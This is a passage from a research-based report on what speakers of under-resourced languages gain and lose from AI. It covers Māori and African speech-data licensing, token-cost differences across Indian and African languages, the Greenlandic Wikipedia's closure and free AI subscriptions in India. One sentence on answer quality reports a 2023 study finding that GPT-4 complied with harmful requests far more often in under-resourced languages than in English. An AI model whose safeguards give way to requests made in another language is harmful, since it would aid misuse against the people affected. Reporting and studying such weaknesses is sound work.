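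Te Hiku built an app called Kōrero Māori ("Speak Māori") to collect new recordings. The app brought in more than 300 hours in its first ten days, according to ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Te Hiku added these to 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio from native speakers.

Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), a repost of a magazine article, reports that Te Hiku's speech recogniser reaches 92% accuracy on Māori and 82% on speech that mixes two languages. Te Hiku also built a transcription service called Kaituhi, a pronunciation app called Rongo and a platform where tribal radio stations can share their programmes.

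Large technology companies then tried to buy the rights to the data, and Te Hiku refused. Peter-Lucas Jones, now Te Hiku's chief executive, explained that outsiders had beaten the language out of Māori grandparents and now wanted to "sell our language back to us as a service" (quoted in Gazibara, *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*).

Te Hiku shares its tools under a kaitiakitanga licence. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship, and a guardian, unlike an owner, holds something on behalf of others. A person who uploads a recording to Kaituhi remains its guardian, and Te Hiku Media forbids anyone to use the service to build Māori datasets or language models. Kukutai (2024) reports in *Science* that the licence for Papa Reo, the interface through which other software can use Te Hiku's speech recogniser, also prohibits surveillance and tracking. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API* explains that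 the organisation rejects ordinary open licences because colonisation left Māori with fewer means to exploit anything that is free to all, so opening their data would expose them to further colonisation.

The licence works mainly because Te Hiku controls the recordings and the service, so it can cut off a customer who breaks the rules instead of having to sue. No court appears to have ruled on the licence. Te Hiku also accepts similar limits on material it receives. When RNZ shared its broadcast archive with Te Hiku in 2024, RNZ ruled out financial gain from the access and any reuse beyond what the two had agreed.

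Te Hiku could refuse because it had its own archive and years of public money, including an award of NZ$13 million for its language platform in 2019, as Scoop reported. New Zealand law also recognises the language as a *taonga*, a treasure that belongs to the Māori people. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, has had fewer resources. The university's *A voice for the future* describes how an approach from Google led to a synthetic Māori voice, built from thousands of sentences recorded by a respected local speaker. Keegan has kept the voice private while three iwi discuss taking over its guardianship. A Wellington company donated a year of the computing power needed to run it.

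Guardians of speech data can protect only the data they hold, and companies can find Māori speech elsewhere. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* points readers to its critique of OpenAI's speech model Whisper, which it treats as a case of colonisation. In July 2026, Te Ao Māori News' *Te reo Maori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* reported on a new Google voice for New Zealand place names. But Te Hiku's idea of guardianship seems to have spread. Google's *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand* names the Māori Language Commission as the first *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of the word list behind that voice, though Google runs the service.

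Who may speak for a language is also a fair question. Taiuru, a Māori commentator on technology, praises Te Hiku's work but notes that the organisation had a conflict of interest when it spoke out against Lionbridge, an American company collecting Māori speech, because Te Hiku was building speech tools itself. Te Hiku's five iwi are also only part of the Māori people.

### Who paid for the African collections

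Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, also began with little money. Chenai Chair, who leads its African Languages Hub, recalls in the interview *Linguistic Diversity* (Chair, 2026) that before the pandemic people laughed them out of rooms for raising AI in African languages. Volunteers built the early datasets. One Masakhane project in Namibia produced more than 5,000 sentences in a dialect of Oshiwambo with English translations, but didn't publish them, because it found no licence that would have benefited the people who wrote them.

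Companies and foundations have since arrived. Chair's advice is to "follow the money", which leads mostly to Google and the Gates Foundation.

| Collection | Who paid | What speakers received | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriVoices-KE: speech, 5 Kenyan languages | Gates Foundation | About $16 per validated hour | CC BY 4.0 |
| Swivuriso: speech, 7 South African languages | Gates Foundation, with a gift from Meta | Payment that varied by language | CC BY 4.0 |
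| WAXAL: speech, 27 African languages | Google and the Gates Foundation | Reports describe Ghana's speakers as volunteers | CC BY 4.0 or CC BY-SA 4.0, depending on the partner |
| GhanaNLP: parallel text, Ghanaian languages | Google | Contributors took part voluntarily | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 |

"SA" stands for share-alike, which means that anyone who publishes an adapted version must use the same licence. "NC" rules out commercial use. *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (2026) gives an email address for companies that want different terms.

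Google's WAXAL is the largest of the four. Universities and companies in Africa gathered more than 14,000 hours of speech between 2021 and 2024 by asking people to describe pictures. They have transcribed 10% to 17% of it. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) states that transcribers earned well above the local hourly average, but gives no pay figure for the people who described the pictures. According to Techpoint Africa, more than 7,000 volunteers contributed at the University of Ghana.

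Siyavora and Diack (2026), in *WAXAL*, Google's announcement of the dataset, stress that the African partners own the data. Ownership has some value for a research department, since the partners keep their own copies and can build on them without asking Google. But according to *WaxalNLP*, the dataset's download page on Hugging Face, Google and the Gates Foundation paid on condition that the dataset be openly accessible, so the partners can't charge for it or refuse anyone access.

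The announcement and the paper both give the licence as CC BY 4.0, but the download page lists that licence only for the University of Ghana's data and a share-alike licence for the rest. Van Gassen (2026), in *Open but Incompatible*, uses this as an example of a misdescribed licence. A company that relied on the announcement could republish altered recordings from Uganda on terms that the Ugandan university never gave. It is unsettled whether the share-alike condition also applies to a model trained on the recordings.

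An individual speaker has almost no bargaining power in these projects because collectors can easily find another. In South Africa, 104 people supplied all 252 hours of isiNdebele, a language with about a million speakers. A speaker who held out for better terms would have lost the fee and changed nothing. A community that objects as a whole has little more power unless nearly everyone keeps to the decision. Chair describes families in which younger people want to record the language and elders say "absolutely not". Chair thinks collectors must accept a community's refusal, but admits to not knowing who gives permission for a language.

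### Licences that ask for something back

Some African researchers have written licences that treat users differently according to their means. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) distinguishes users in Africa and other developing countries from users elsewhere, so that richer users can be asked for a share of the benefits. It also requires people who adapt the data to share the result within the region. Mozilla Data Collective's *DhoNam* (2025) is a set of Dholuo recordings that a centre at Maseno University in Kenya released under NOODL in December.

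*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) presents the Esethu licence, which lets anyone use the data for research but requires companies to make a separate agreement. African companies pay nothing, while others pay a fee that must go towards making more data, which means more paid work for speakers. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it is based elsewhere and its largest shareholding is African.

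Rajab and colleagues project that fees could pay to expand their first dataset, ten hours of isiXhosa from eight speakers, to 893 hours within a year. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of the dataset's original cost and grows by 20% a quarter. Over a year, that adds up to about 16% of the original cost, enough for fewer than two more hours at the same price per hour. The stated assumptions don't account for the other 880 or so hours. They give no other revenue figure and report no fee paid by any company.

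Charging a fee also works only if there is no free substitute. Ten months after the Esethu paper, Swivuriso published 504 hours of isiXhosa under CC BY 4.0, and three people worked on both projects. In Kenya, researchers at Maseno University led AfriVoices-KE, which offers 723 hours of Dholuo under CC BY 4.0 alongside the smaller set under NOODL. A foreign company has little reason to pay for the restricted recordings in either language. The makers may have had good reasons to release this data openly, but the funded open collections have removed most of the bargaining power that the new licences were meant to create.

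Both licences rely on copyright and contract. To enforce them, the makers would have to discover a breach and then sue, perhaps abroad. Discovering a breach is difficult because the recordings used to train a model can't be identified from the finished model. Japan and Singapore, among others, allow companies to train AI on copyrighted works without permission, at least in some circumstances. No court appears to have ruled on either licence.

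Other rights holders have had more success. JW300 was a collection of parallel texts from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website, and Masakhane's volunteers trained many of their early translation systems on it. Van Gassen reports that OPUS, a public library of translation data, removed JW300 after a legal audit confirmed that the collection broke the website's terms. Enforcing those terms protected the publisher but took a source away from researchers who had few others.

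Karya, an organisation in India, pays people to record speech on their phones and promises them a further payment whenever it resells the data. Because Karya controls the sale, contributors do not need to sue a distant company to receive a royalty, but they have to trust Karya to keep the data off the open market and report its sales honestly. Evidence of how much they have received in royalties is hard to find, and the sums may be modest. If the Kenyan recordings had sold for $100,000 and half had gone to the speakers, each would have received about $11, roughly what they earned for recording. Royalties are also impossible for data that anyone can download for free. Wanzare and colleagues decided against using Karya's platform partly because they wanted open-source software.

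### Openness and computing power

Supporters of open data can point to what people have already done with it. *MGhana-ST* (2026) added translations by native speakers to existing recordings in four Ghanaian languages and varieties, without paying for new recordings. Meta's speech model covers more than 1,000 languages but had no support for Dagbani or Ikposo, two of the languages in WAXAL. Diack and colleagues added both by training the model on the WAXAL data. Under Te Hiku's licence, by contrast, even a Māori researcher can't use Kaituhi's transcripts to build a dataset without Te Hiku's consent.

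Combining datasets also combines their licence restrictions. Van Gassen audited more than 20 families of African language data and found that nobody may publish a dataset that mixes share-alike with non-commercial material. Some licences forbid altered versions, which rules out adding the labels that researchers need. Each new licence with its own conditions makes datasets harder to combine. A large company can pay lawyers to resolve the conflicts or record its own speakers, while a student in Niamey is more likely to give up. Small languages are hurt most, since they may have only two or three datasets to combine.

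Critics such as Rajab and colleagues reply that an equal right to use data is worth much more to whoever has the most computing power. The two big speech projects illustrate this. Diack and colleagues, a team of Google researchers and their African partners, trained 192 versions of three models and cut errors by 58% for OpenAI's model, 56% for Google's own and 17% for Meta's. Marivate and colleagues, who collected the South African speech, could not get its full benefit because they had two graphics processors and lacked the computing power to keep training until their models stopped improving.

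All three models in the WAXAL study are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Local developers can start from a model that cost millions to train and adapt it with local data, but they depend on large companies continuing to give such models away.

In *Provocation*, Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024) ask who gains when a model gets better at representing a marginalised group. They imagine Thuy, a Vietnamese activist who labels photographs of her culture for a company that makes an image generator. The company pays her once, then puts the improved model behind a paywall, so her community has to pay to use a model that her labour improved. Textbook publishers who used to consult people like Thuy may stop, because the model now gives them a passable picture. Dalal and colleagues want developers to tell participants exactly which benefits they can expect and what those benefits depend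 on.

Thuy's case is invented and concerns pictures, but she was paid once, like the people who contributed to the Kenyan and Nigerian speech projects. Her company kept her data to itself, whereas a Kenyan firm can use the Kikuyu recordings to compete with companies that charge too much. Such competition is the best protection against the buying back that Dalal and colleagues describe, but only if the firm can afford to train and run a model. Nobody has measured how much companies have earned from any of these datasets, or how many local firms have used them to win customers, so the dispute rests more on argument than on results.

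Chair warns of another danger, that states and companies will be able to follow what people say in their own languages, which Heeks calls legibility. A language that machines can't transcribe protects its speakers somewhat, because anyone monitoring their calls or radio programmes has to hire people who understand it. Speech recognition removes most of that cost. In New Zealand, the media-monitoring company Isentia now offers Māori speech recognition so that its customers can track keywords across broadcasts, according to Scoop's *Language Accessibility Drives Speech Recognition Innovation From Isentia*. Monitoring published media is legal and fairly harmless, but the same method works on private calls. Chair notes that some of the countries involved are still developing their data protection laws.

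Royalties and fees don't reduce the risk that recordings will be used for surveillance, and an open licence makes that use hard to prevent. Te Hiku has some control because it runs its recogniser as a service with rules against surveillance, but it can't stop the police or anyone else from using another company's model. Projects could easily ask speakers about surveillance specifically when they give consent, because the people who described pictures of farms for a phone app may never have thought of it.

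### The five questions

1. **Is the person better off than if left out?** People who were paid to record are probably slightly better off, by about $10 each on average in Kenya. Their neighbours can use the resulting tools without having recorded anything. Whether those tools are good enough to matter is a separate question.

2. **Who takes most of the gain?** Nobody has published figures that would show it. Open data is free to everyone, and large companies are best placed to use it. Universities in Africa have gained datasets, staff and publications. In Te Hiku's case, most of the gain has stayed with Māori organisations.

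3. **What does leaving cost?** A speaker can stop recording at any time and lose only the fee, but can't withdraw clips that others have already downloaded. A community can't really leave, since a hundred or so willing speakers are enough to build a dataset.

4. **Who can change the terms?** Before release, the funder and the institution that collects the data can. After an open release nobody can tighten the terms on copies already in circulation. Te Hiku can still change its own, because it kept control of the recordings and the service.

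5. **Who bears the cost of failure?** Speakers do if someone clones their voices. If a government uses speech recognition to listen in, everyone who speaks the language is exposed, including people who refused to take part. People who will never see the recordings may also meet them as customers, when a chatbot charges them to talk in their own language.

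## What speakers of under-resourced languages get from AI

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a single letter. Customers pay one price per million tokens they send and a higher price per million the model writes back. The price per token is the same in every language, but the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so it costs more in those languages.

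### Why the same sentence takes more tokens

The program that splits text into tokens is called a tokenizer. Its makers usually start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. In a large sample of writing, they repeatedly join the most common pair of neighbouring pieces until they have a list of perhaps 100,000 or 200,000. English dominates the samples, so the list includes most everyday English words whole. A letter in the script of Odia, a language of eastern India, takes three bytes to store. If few combinations of those bytes are on the list, a single Odia letter can use as many tokens as an English word, or more.

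In 2023, Petrov and colleagues showed that the same text could need about 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another, as Somide recounts in *The African Language Tax* (2026). Ahia and colleagues found that year, across 22 languages, that these differences made the same service more expensive for some speakers than for others. Newer tokenizers have narrowed the gap a good deal.

*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counted the tokens in 2,009 sentences professionally translated into the languages of India. The table shows how many tokens each language needs for each English token.

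| Language | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

Results from Sarvam, an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages, suggest that much of the gap in token counts comes from the choice of tokens in the tokenizer's vocabulary, not from the languages themselves. Some gap remains, though. Mizo needs 1.8 to 2.1 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokenizer, although it uses Latin letters. OpenAI's newer tokenizer is slightly worse for Santali than its old one.

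With GPT-4's tokenizer, Hindi typed in Latin letters took about 60% fewer tokens than Hindi script, so people who paid by the token paid more to use their own script. The two spellings now take about the same number of tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer, and Hindi script takes fewer with Sarvam's.

Results for African languages are similar. Somide compared 11 tokenizers, and those of two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 and Meta's Llama 4, did best on average. The same Amharic text takes 3.04 tokens a word with Gemma 4 and 8.97 with GPT-5. All 11 handle N'Ko, a West African script, poorly.

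Somide's comparisons with English are less reliable because they use the ratio of tokens per word to estimate how many more tokens a language needs to say the same thing. That works only if both languages need the same number of words. The Zulu word *ngiyakuthanda*, for example, means "I love you". If the Zulu takes six tokens and the English three, Zulu uses six times as many tokens per word but only twice as many for the whole message. Comparing two tokenizers on the same Amharic text avoids this problem because the number of words is the same.

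A low token count can also be misleading. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) found that the tokenizer of Tucano, a Brazilian model, replaced up to half the text in some scripts with a single symbol for "unknown". Such text would need few tokens, but the model could not read it.

### What a conversation costs

Arimbur and colleagues imagine a customer-service chat that uses 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens in English. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens for GPT-5 and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, the English chat costs $0.001 for input and $0.004 for output, or half a cent in total. For another language, multiplying both token counts by its ratio in the table gives the chat's token use.

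| Language | Tokens in | Tokens out | Cost of one chat | Cost of 100,000 chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800 | 400 | $0.0050 | $500 |
| Hindi | 1,256 | 628 | $0.0079 | $785 |
| Odia | 4,008 | 2,004 | $0.0251 | $2,505 |

The actual difference would be smaller if the company gave the model a long set of standing instructions in English, since those cost the same whatever language the customer speaks. The choice of model also affects the cost more than the language does. On Sarvam 105B, the 100,000 chats in Odia would cost about $55, roughly a ninth of what the same chats would cost in English on GPT-5. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of models in many languages, lists output prices from $0.19 per million tokens for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to $50 for Claude Fable 5. A cheaper model may give worse answers.

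Text that uses more tokens is more expensive to process and takes a model longer to write. A model can also handle only a fixed number of tokens at once, so an Odia user of GPT-5 can give it about a fifth as much text as an English user. Exchange rates raise prices further, because the large American providers charge in dollars. By Somide's figures, the naira fell from about 900 to the dollar in January 2024 to 1,360 in June 2026, which raised the cost of an identical service in Nigeria by 51%.

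People using a free chatbot don't pay this bill, but a bank or clinic that builds a service on the model does. It may then charge its customers or patients more, keep the answers short or leave the language out.

### How good the answers are

Speakers of under-resourced languages can face higher bills for worse answers. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) finds that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 do fairly well in African languages on average, but that every model tested does better in English. The gap depends on the task. Gemini 2.0 identified a text's topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Translating from English or French into African languages was much harder. People rely on this skill when they use a model to write in a language they don't speak.

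The differences between African languages are also large. Somide collected GPT-4o's scores in 15 languages on three tests, covering general knowledge, logical inference and school mathematics. The model averaged 74% in Swahili, 59% in Amharic and 37% in Wolof. In Lingala, it scored 33% on the inference test, which has three possible answers, so it did no better than guessing.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have replaced them several times since. It is hard to say how much of the gap the newest models have closed, because comparisons by language are published well after new models are released. The evidence for South Asian languages is weaker still. Arimbur and colleagues counted tokens but did not test answers. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026), a commentary, warns that someone who asks for an email in Tamil may get a muddled draft in English,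 but it does not show how often that happens.

Safeguards have also been weaker in under-resourced languages. Yong, Menghini and Bach reported in 2023 that GPT-4 complied with harmful requests far more often in these languages than in English. Newer models may behave differently.

Somide found almost no correlation between a language's token cost and GPT-4o's accuracy in it, and rejects the idea that people who pay more get less accurate answers. Wolof and Swahili have nearly identical token costs, but the model is twice as accurate in Swahili, probably because its training data included far more Swahili.

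But Somide compares African languages only with one another. All of them cost more than English, and the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* finds that their average quality is lower. So speakers of African languages do, on average, pay more than English speakers for worse answers, even though the most expensive African languages aren't the ones with the worst answers.

### Language and the number of users

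One would expect fewer people to use a service that works worse in their language. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, tested this across 147 countries and economies. In 2025 about 10% of working-age people used AI in countries whose main language is under-resourced, compared with 21% elsewhere. Most of that difference reflects poverty and poor infrastructure. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, the researchers estimated that 12.1% of working-age people in these countries would have used AI if language had not been a barrier. That is 2.1 percentage points, or about a fifth, more than actually did.

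The estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 4% to 38%. Four methods gave gaps of 1.7 to 2.3 points, and two of the four results were not quite distinguishable from zero. The gap did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025.

Misra and colleagues sorted countries crudely, giving each one a single main language that GPT-5 picked out of a reference book. Kenya and Nigeria therefore count as countries with a well-resourced language, although most Kenyan languages have no public digital resources. Paraguay does too, although many Paraguayans speak Guarani, which the paper names as an example of an under-resourced language. These mistakes probably hide part of the gap, and Misra and colleagues report similar or larger effects when they sorted countries differently.

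Misra and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' poor performance, but they did not measure performance in each country. They acknowledge that literacy could explain some of the gap. A comparison of countries cannot establish their claim that better training data is the "only solution".

The study also treats every missing user as a loss. Some of these people may have tried a chatbot, found it useless in their language and sensibly gone back to asking a neighbour, an option they still have. A poor service is worse when it also damages the alternatives, which seems most likely in the small editions of Wikipedia.

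### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

Wikipedia has more than 340 active language editions, all dependent on volunteers. In September 2025 the committee that oversees new and failing editions agreed to close the one in Greenlandic, an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a copy of the decision, gives the reasons. Only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. People had filled the site with output from experimental Greenlandic translation programs and, more recently, tools such as Google Translate, which was often nonsense. The one active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic, kept deleting the nonsense but had no help.

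Eurac Research's *Greenland*, which draws on a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the Greenlandic Wikipedia, found many pages that looked like Greenlandic only to people who couldn't read it. The essay also explains that Greenlandic writers were scarce because educated Greenlanders do much of their reading and writing in Danish, which is the main language of upper secondary school and still dominates public administration.

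Greenland never had a thriving encyclopaedia for AI to ruin, but AI made it easy for outsiders to publish in Greenlandic without knowing the language. Before programs could produce Greenlandic, well-meaning foreigners had to learn some of it to write in it.

Other small Wikipedia editions have problems that are older than chatbots. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) filtered every non-English edition for text in the wrong script and for duplicates. The filters removed 29% of articles and 12% of the text. The Yorùbá edition lost almost 60% of its articles, many of which contained only the word for "reference". In Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, 48 pages about different towns had the same text. Most of this comes from bots, templates and copying, not language models.

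Small editions can still be good. Of the languages with the fewest digital resources, 113 had editions in the top quality group, probably because dedicated volunteers maintain them.

### From bad articles to bad models

Critics fear a loop in which a model writes poor Greenlandic, somebody publishes it, a company collects the page as training data, and the next model learns from it and writes worse. The evidence varies from step to step.

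The committee's decision documents the first two steps for Greenlandic, in which tools produced nonsense and people published it. It is less clear how common this is elsewhere. Tatariya and colleagues' script filter caught crude cases, such as an Assamese article on Alexander Fleming that was mostly copied from English, but they say that fluent-looking machine translation is hard to detect without human readers. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang et al., 2026) estimates the influence of language models at about 1% in certain categories of article. That average is a poor guide to tiny editions, where one enthusiast with a translation tool can write most of the pages.

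Developers train on Wikipedia. Google used it for multilingual BERT, an influential early model. Wikipedia has also been used to train a program that sorts web pages by language, so a bad edition could affect which pages are classified as Greenlandic. It is unknown whether any current model learned from the nonsense Wehr found. Companies filter their data, and a careful one might have removed it.

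Eurac Research describes a "doom loop" in which bad translations enter training data, and new models learn from them and translate unreliably in turn. It writes that bad translations "may" enter the data, which is about as far as the evidence goes, but presents the rest of the loop as established fact. The claim that the next model gets worse is mostly inference. The closest evidence comes from Tatariya and colleagues, who trained models on both raw and filtered Wikipedia text. The models trained on filtered text mostly did as well or better, with the largest gains in the lower-quality editions, so poor text can do harm or at least add nothing. But the filtering removed wrong scripts and duplicates, not bad translations, and the study did not follow a model through several rounds of the loop.

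In *SMOL* (2025), a set of professional translations for 115 under-represented languages, Google researchers warn that their data could lead to more AI-generated text in those languages online and spoil later collections from the web. They also worry that users will overestimate the quality of the translations. They still judged the release worthwhile, and report that the native speakers they consulted were enthusiastic about technology in their languages, although others in those communities may not be.

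### What editors did

The Greenlandic edition's remaining articles were to move to Wikimedia's incubator, where new editions wait until they have enough editors. An edition can leave the incubator. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) reports that an edition in Nawat, an indigenous language of El Salvador, won recognition in January 2026 after 16 years there. It was dormant for much of that time before a group revived it by recruiting and training people.

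Larger Wikipedia editions can enforce rules on AI text. The Decoder reports that the German-language edition voted in February 2026 to ban text created or edited with language models, and can permanently block repeat offenders. The English edition has instead organised a clean-up. Both approaches need volunteers who can recognise bad text. The Greenlandic edition lacked them, so a ban there would have changed little.

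There are responsible alternatives to a ban. The National Library of Wales' *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language* describes a project that used ChatGPT to summarise and translate English Wikipedia articles that had no Welsh version. The tool is much the same as in Greenland, but Wales has an institution whose staff can read the output.

### A poor service or none

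People who favour extending AI to more languages argue that a worse service is better than none and is improving. For speakers of Hindi or Swahili this seems right. Hindi text used to need nearly five times as many tokens as the same text in English, and now needs about one and a half times as many. Competitors offer cheaper models. The answers are often good enough to use, and anyone who finds them poor can stop using them.

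The opposing argument is that speakers of these languages pay more for worse service while the sources in their own language deteriorate. The first claim is true on average, though the price gap is closing. The second is well supported for Greenlandic and plausible for other languages with few writers online, but nobody has shown that the decline in sources makes later models worse.

In a language with few writers and readers, a poor machine translator can do more harm than having none, because most of the people using it to publish can't tell that its output is wrong. Bad machine text is less of a problem in a language with many writers and readers, where it is a small share of what is online and somebody will notice it. A company could reduce the harm by asking fluent speakers to test a translator before release, and by not letting it write in a language until they find the output acceptable.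 Using a translator to read a foreign text carries less of this risk, as long as readers don't republish the translation.

### The five questions

1. **Is the person better off than if left out?** Speakers of larger languages probably are. In Wolof or Santali the gain may be very small, and no trial has measured it. People looking for reliable text in Greenlandic were worse off once nonsense filled one of the few places to find it.

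2. **Who takes most of the gain?** The extra charge for Odia isn't simply profit, because the provider also has to run the model for longer. Much of it is waste, which comes from the provider's choice of tokenizer and ends up on the customer's bill. Providers don't publish accounts that would show what they earn by language.

3. **What does leaving cost?** Very little for someone who can use English or another large language instead. A business can switch to a model that costs a tenth as much, if the answers are good enough. Speakers who avoid AI altogether still find its output when they search in their own language.

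4. **Who can change the terms?** The model's maker fixes the tokenizer before training, and customers can't alter it afterwards. Competitors have pushed the cost down, and open-weight models let local developers choose. Wikipedia's editors can delete or ban bad text if there are enough of them. Speakers have no formal say in whether a company adds their language.

5. **Who bears the cost of failure?** Readers who trust a wrong answer do, as do the few volunteers who clean up bad text. Companies that offer a language badly lose little, because its speakers were never a large part of their revenue. India is different, with so many potential customers that AI companies have given their assistants away.

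## Free AI assistants in India

Between July and November 2025, three American AI companies offered free subscriptions to hundreds of millions of people in India. On 17 July Airtel (2025), India's second-largest phone network, announced that all 360 million of its customers would get a free year of Perplexity Pro, the paid version of an assistant that searches the web and links to its sources. Days earlier, Google had offered Indian college students a free year of AI Pro, which gives fuller access to its Gemini assistant, according to Rest of World, a publication on technology outside the West. In October Google extended the offer to customers of Jio, the largest network. OpenAI then gave away a year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan.

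| Offer | Start | Free period | Who could claim it | Normal price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Pro, through Airtel | 17 July 2025 | 12 months | Any Airtel customer, until 16 January 2026 | 17,000 rupees (about $200) a year |
| Google AI Pro, through Jio | 30 October 2025 | 18 months | Customers on unlimited 5G plans, starting with ages 18 to 25 | 1,950 rupees a month |
| ChatGPT Go | 4 November 2025 | 12 months | Anyone in India who signed up during the promotion | 399 rupees a month |

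The normal prices overstate what the offers were worth to most people who took them. Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Google Partner to Accelerate India's AI Revolution* (2025), a release from Jio's parent company, valued the 18 months of AI Pro at 35,100 rupees, or 1,950 rupees a month. That is more than five times the price of the cheapest qualifying phone plan, which was 349 rupees according to Business Today's *Reliance, Google partner to offer free Gemini Pro AI access* (2025). Few 20-year-olds on that plan would have paid 1,950 rupees a month for an assistant.

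Users in India could also have used AI without the offers. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?* says that free users, like Go subscribers, now get unlimited everyday text chats. Go mainly adds more image generation, file uploads and data analysis, and a longer memory.

### When the free year ran out

Airtel advertised its offer without mentioning a bank card. In December 2025 Perplexity told users by email that they had to add a payment method to keep their free access, as Business Today's *Airtel users need a new card requirement* (2025) reported. Perplexity would charge the card when the free period ended unless they had cancelled. The company said the change would protect the programme for "legitimate users".

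According to Padmanabhan's *From 'free for a year' to card-on-file* (2026), Airtel gave a different account, saying that its terms had not changed and that nobody would pay by default at the end. But Perplexity ran the billing. Shiv Putcha, a director at the research firm GSMA Intelligence, called the change "just plain wrong" and thought Airtel shared the responsibility because the customers were its own. Adobe tells customers that Airtel's free year of Adobe Express, a design program, needs no payment details, so an offer like this can work without a card.

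Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026) brings together the best figures on what users did next, which are estimates by two app-analytics firms, Sensor Tower and Appfigures. Perplexity's monthly users in India rose from an average of 2.6 million in the first half of 2025 to 22 million that October, then fell to 14 million in July 2026. The price was probably not the main reason for the fall, because by the end of July free access had run out only for people who had claimed the offer in its first two weeks. Some people probably lost interest, and others may have refused to provide card details.

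Perplexity's revenue from its Indian app rose by about 60%, from a low base, after the offer closed to new users. Appfigures puts net revenue for July 2026 at $156,000, roughly equal to 10,000 people paying $17 a month, or fewer than one in a thousand active users. The estimate leaves out people who pay on the website, and most users had no reason to pay yet. It also includes people who forgot to cancel, whom Sensor Tower can't distinguish from those who chose to stay.

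OpenAI asked for a payment method from the start, and The Week's *ChatGPT Go 1-year free trial for Indian users comes with THIS catch* (2025) advised readers to set a calendar reminder. Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026) reports that the first free years ended on 4 November 2026, after which Go costs 399 rupees a month unless the user cancels. It is too early to know how many people will keep paying.

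Kanchwala's *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (2026) describes an offer of 99 rupees a month for three months, a quarter of the normal price. Some users saw it when they tried to cancel, after giving price as their reason and naming Gemini as their alternative. The discount is a good measure of the bargaining power users gain from a credible threat to switch. Subscribers who never tried to cancel did not see the offer.

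The most expensive renewals, for AI Pro, are due to start on 30 April 2027, when the 18 months end for Jio customers who claimed it on the first day.

### How a free subscription can pay

The simplest way for a company to profit from a free year is to get people used to the product and then charge for it. Suppose a company spends 50 rupees a month (an invented figure) serving each free user. A free year for 100 people costs it 60,000 rupees. Each person who stays on at 399 rupees a month brings in 349 rupees after costs, or 4,188 a year. The company recovers its money within a year of starting to charge if 15 of the 100 stay, and within three years if five do.

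Many users understand why companies offer free access. Rufaid Sideeq, a biology student at Delhi University, told Rest of World that Google was trying to attract as many students as possible until Gemini became their preferred AI. Sideeq found Gemini quicker than searching the web but was unsure whether he would pay for it. A student like him loses little if the company's strategy fails. The risk is greater for someone who has built a business or a course of study around features that later become expensive.

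Conversion on this scale would be unusual in India. Only about 18% of the country's 547 million viewers of online video services pay for one, according to The Secretariat's *Airtel Is Giving Free Perplexity AI*. Companies therefore have reason to make money from people who never subscribe, most obviously through advertising.

OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in India in late August 2026, as Gupta reported in *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (2026). The labelled adverts appear below answers for adults on the Free and Go plans. People who had signed up for a free year of Go the previous November therefore saw adverts before the year ended, and those who now pay 399 rupees see them too. More than 50 brands were due to start advertising that week, and small businesses would soon be able to buy adverts with a daily budget of 725 rupees.

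Advertising brings in much less per person than a subscription. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported on 31 August that adverts were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year worldwide. ChatGPT had just passed a billion weekly users, so that is about a dollar a year each, although adverts had not yet reached every country. A year of Go at the Indian price brings in around $50. But adverts earn something from people who will never subscribe, which gives OpenAI a reason to keep a free plan. Users get a service that is less likely to disappear, in exchange for adverts based on what they ask about.

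OpenAI keeps adverts away from sensitive or regulated topics, including health, mental health and politics, but its examples do not include borrowing. An advert for a two-week loan below an answer about money trouble would reach people when they are least able to compare prices, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI's rules would prevent this.

Users' conversations are also valuable as training data. Payal Arora, a professor at Utrecht University who studies AI and inclusion, told Rest of World that India is a key source of such data because its many languages and messy real-world conditions make models more robust everywhere. In return, Indian users might get better answers in Hindi or Tamil. Nobody has published an estimate of what their chats are worth, so it is impossible to say whether a free year is a fair exchange.

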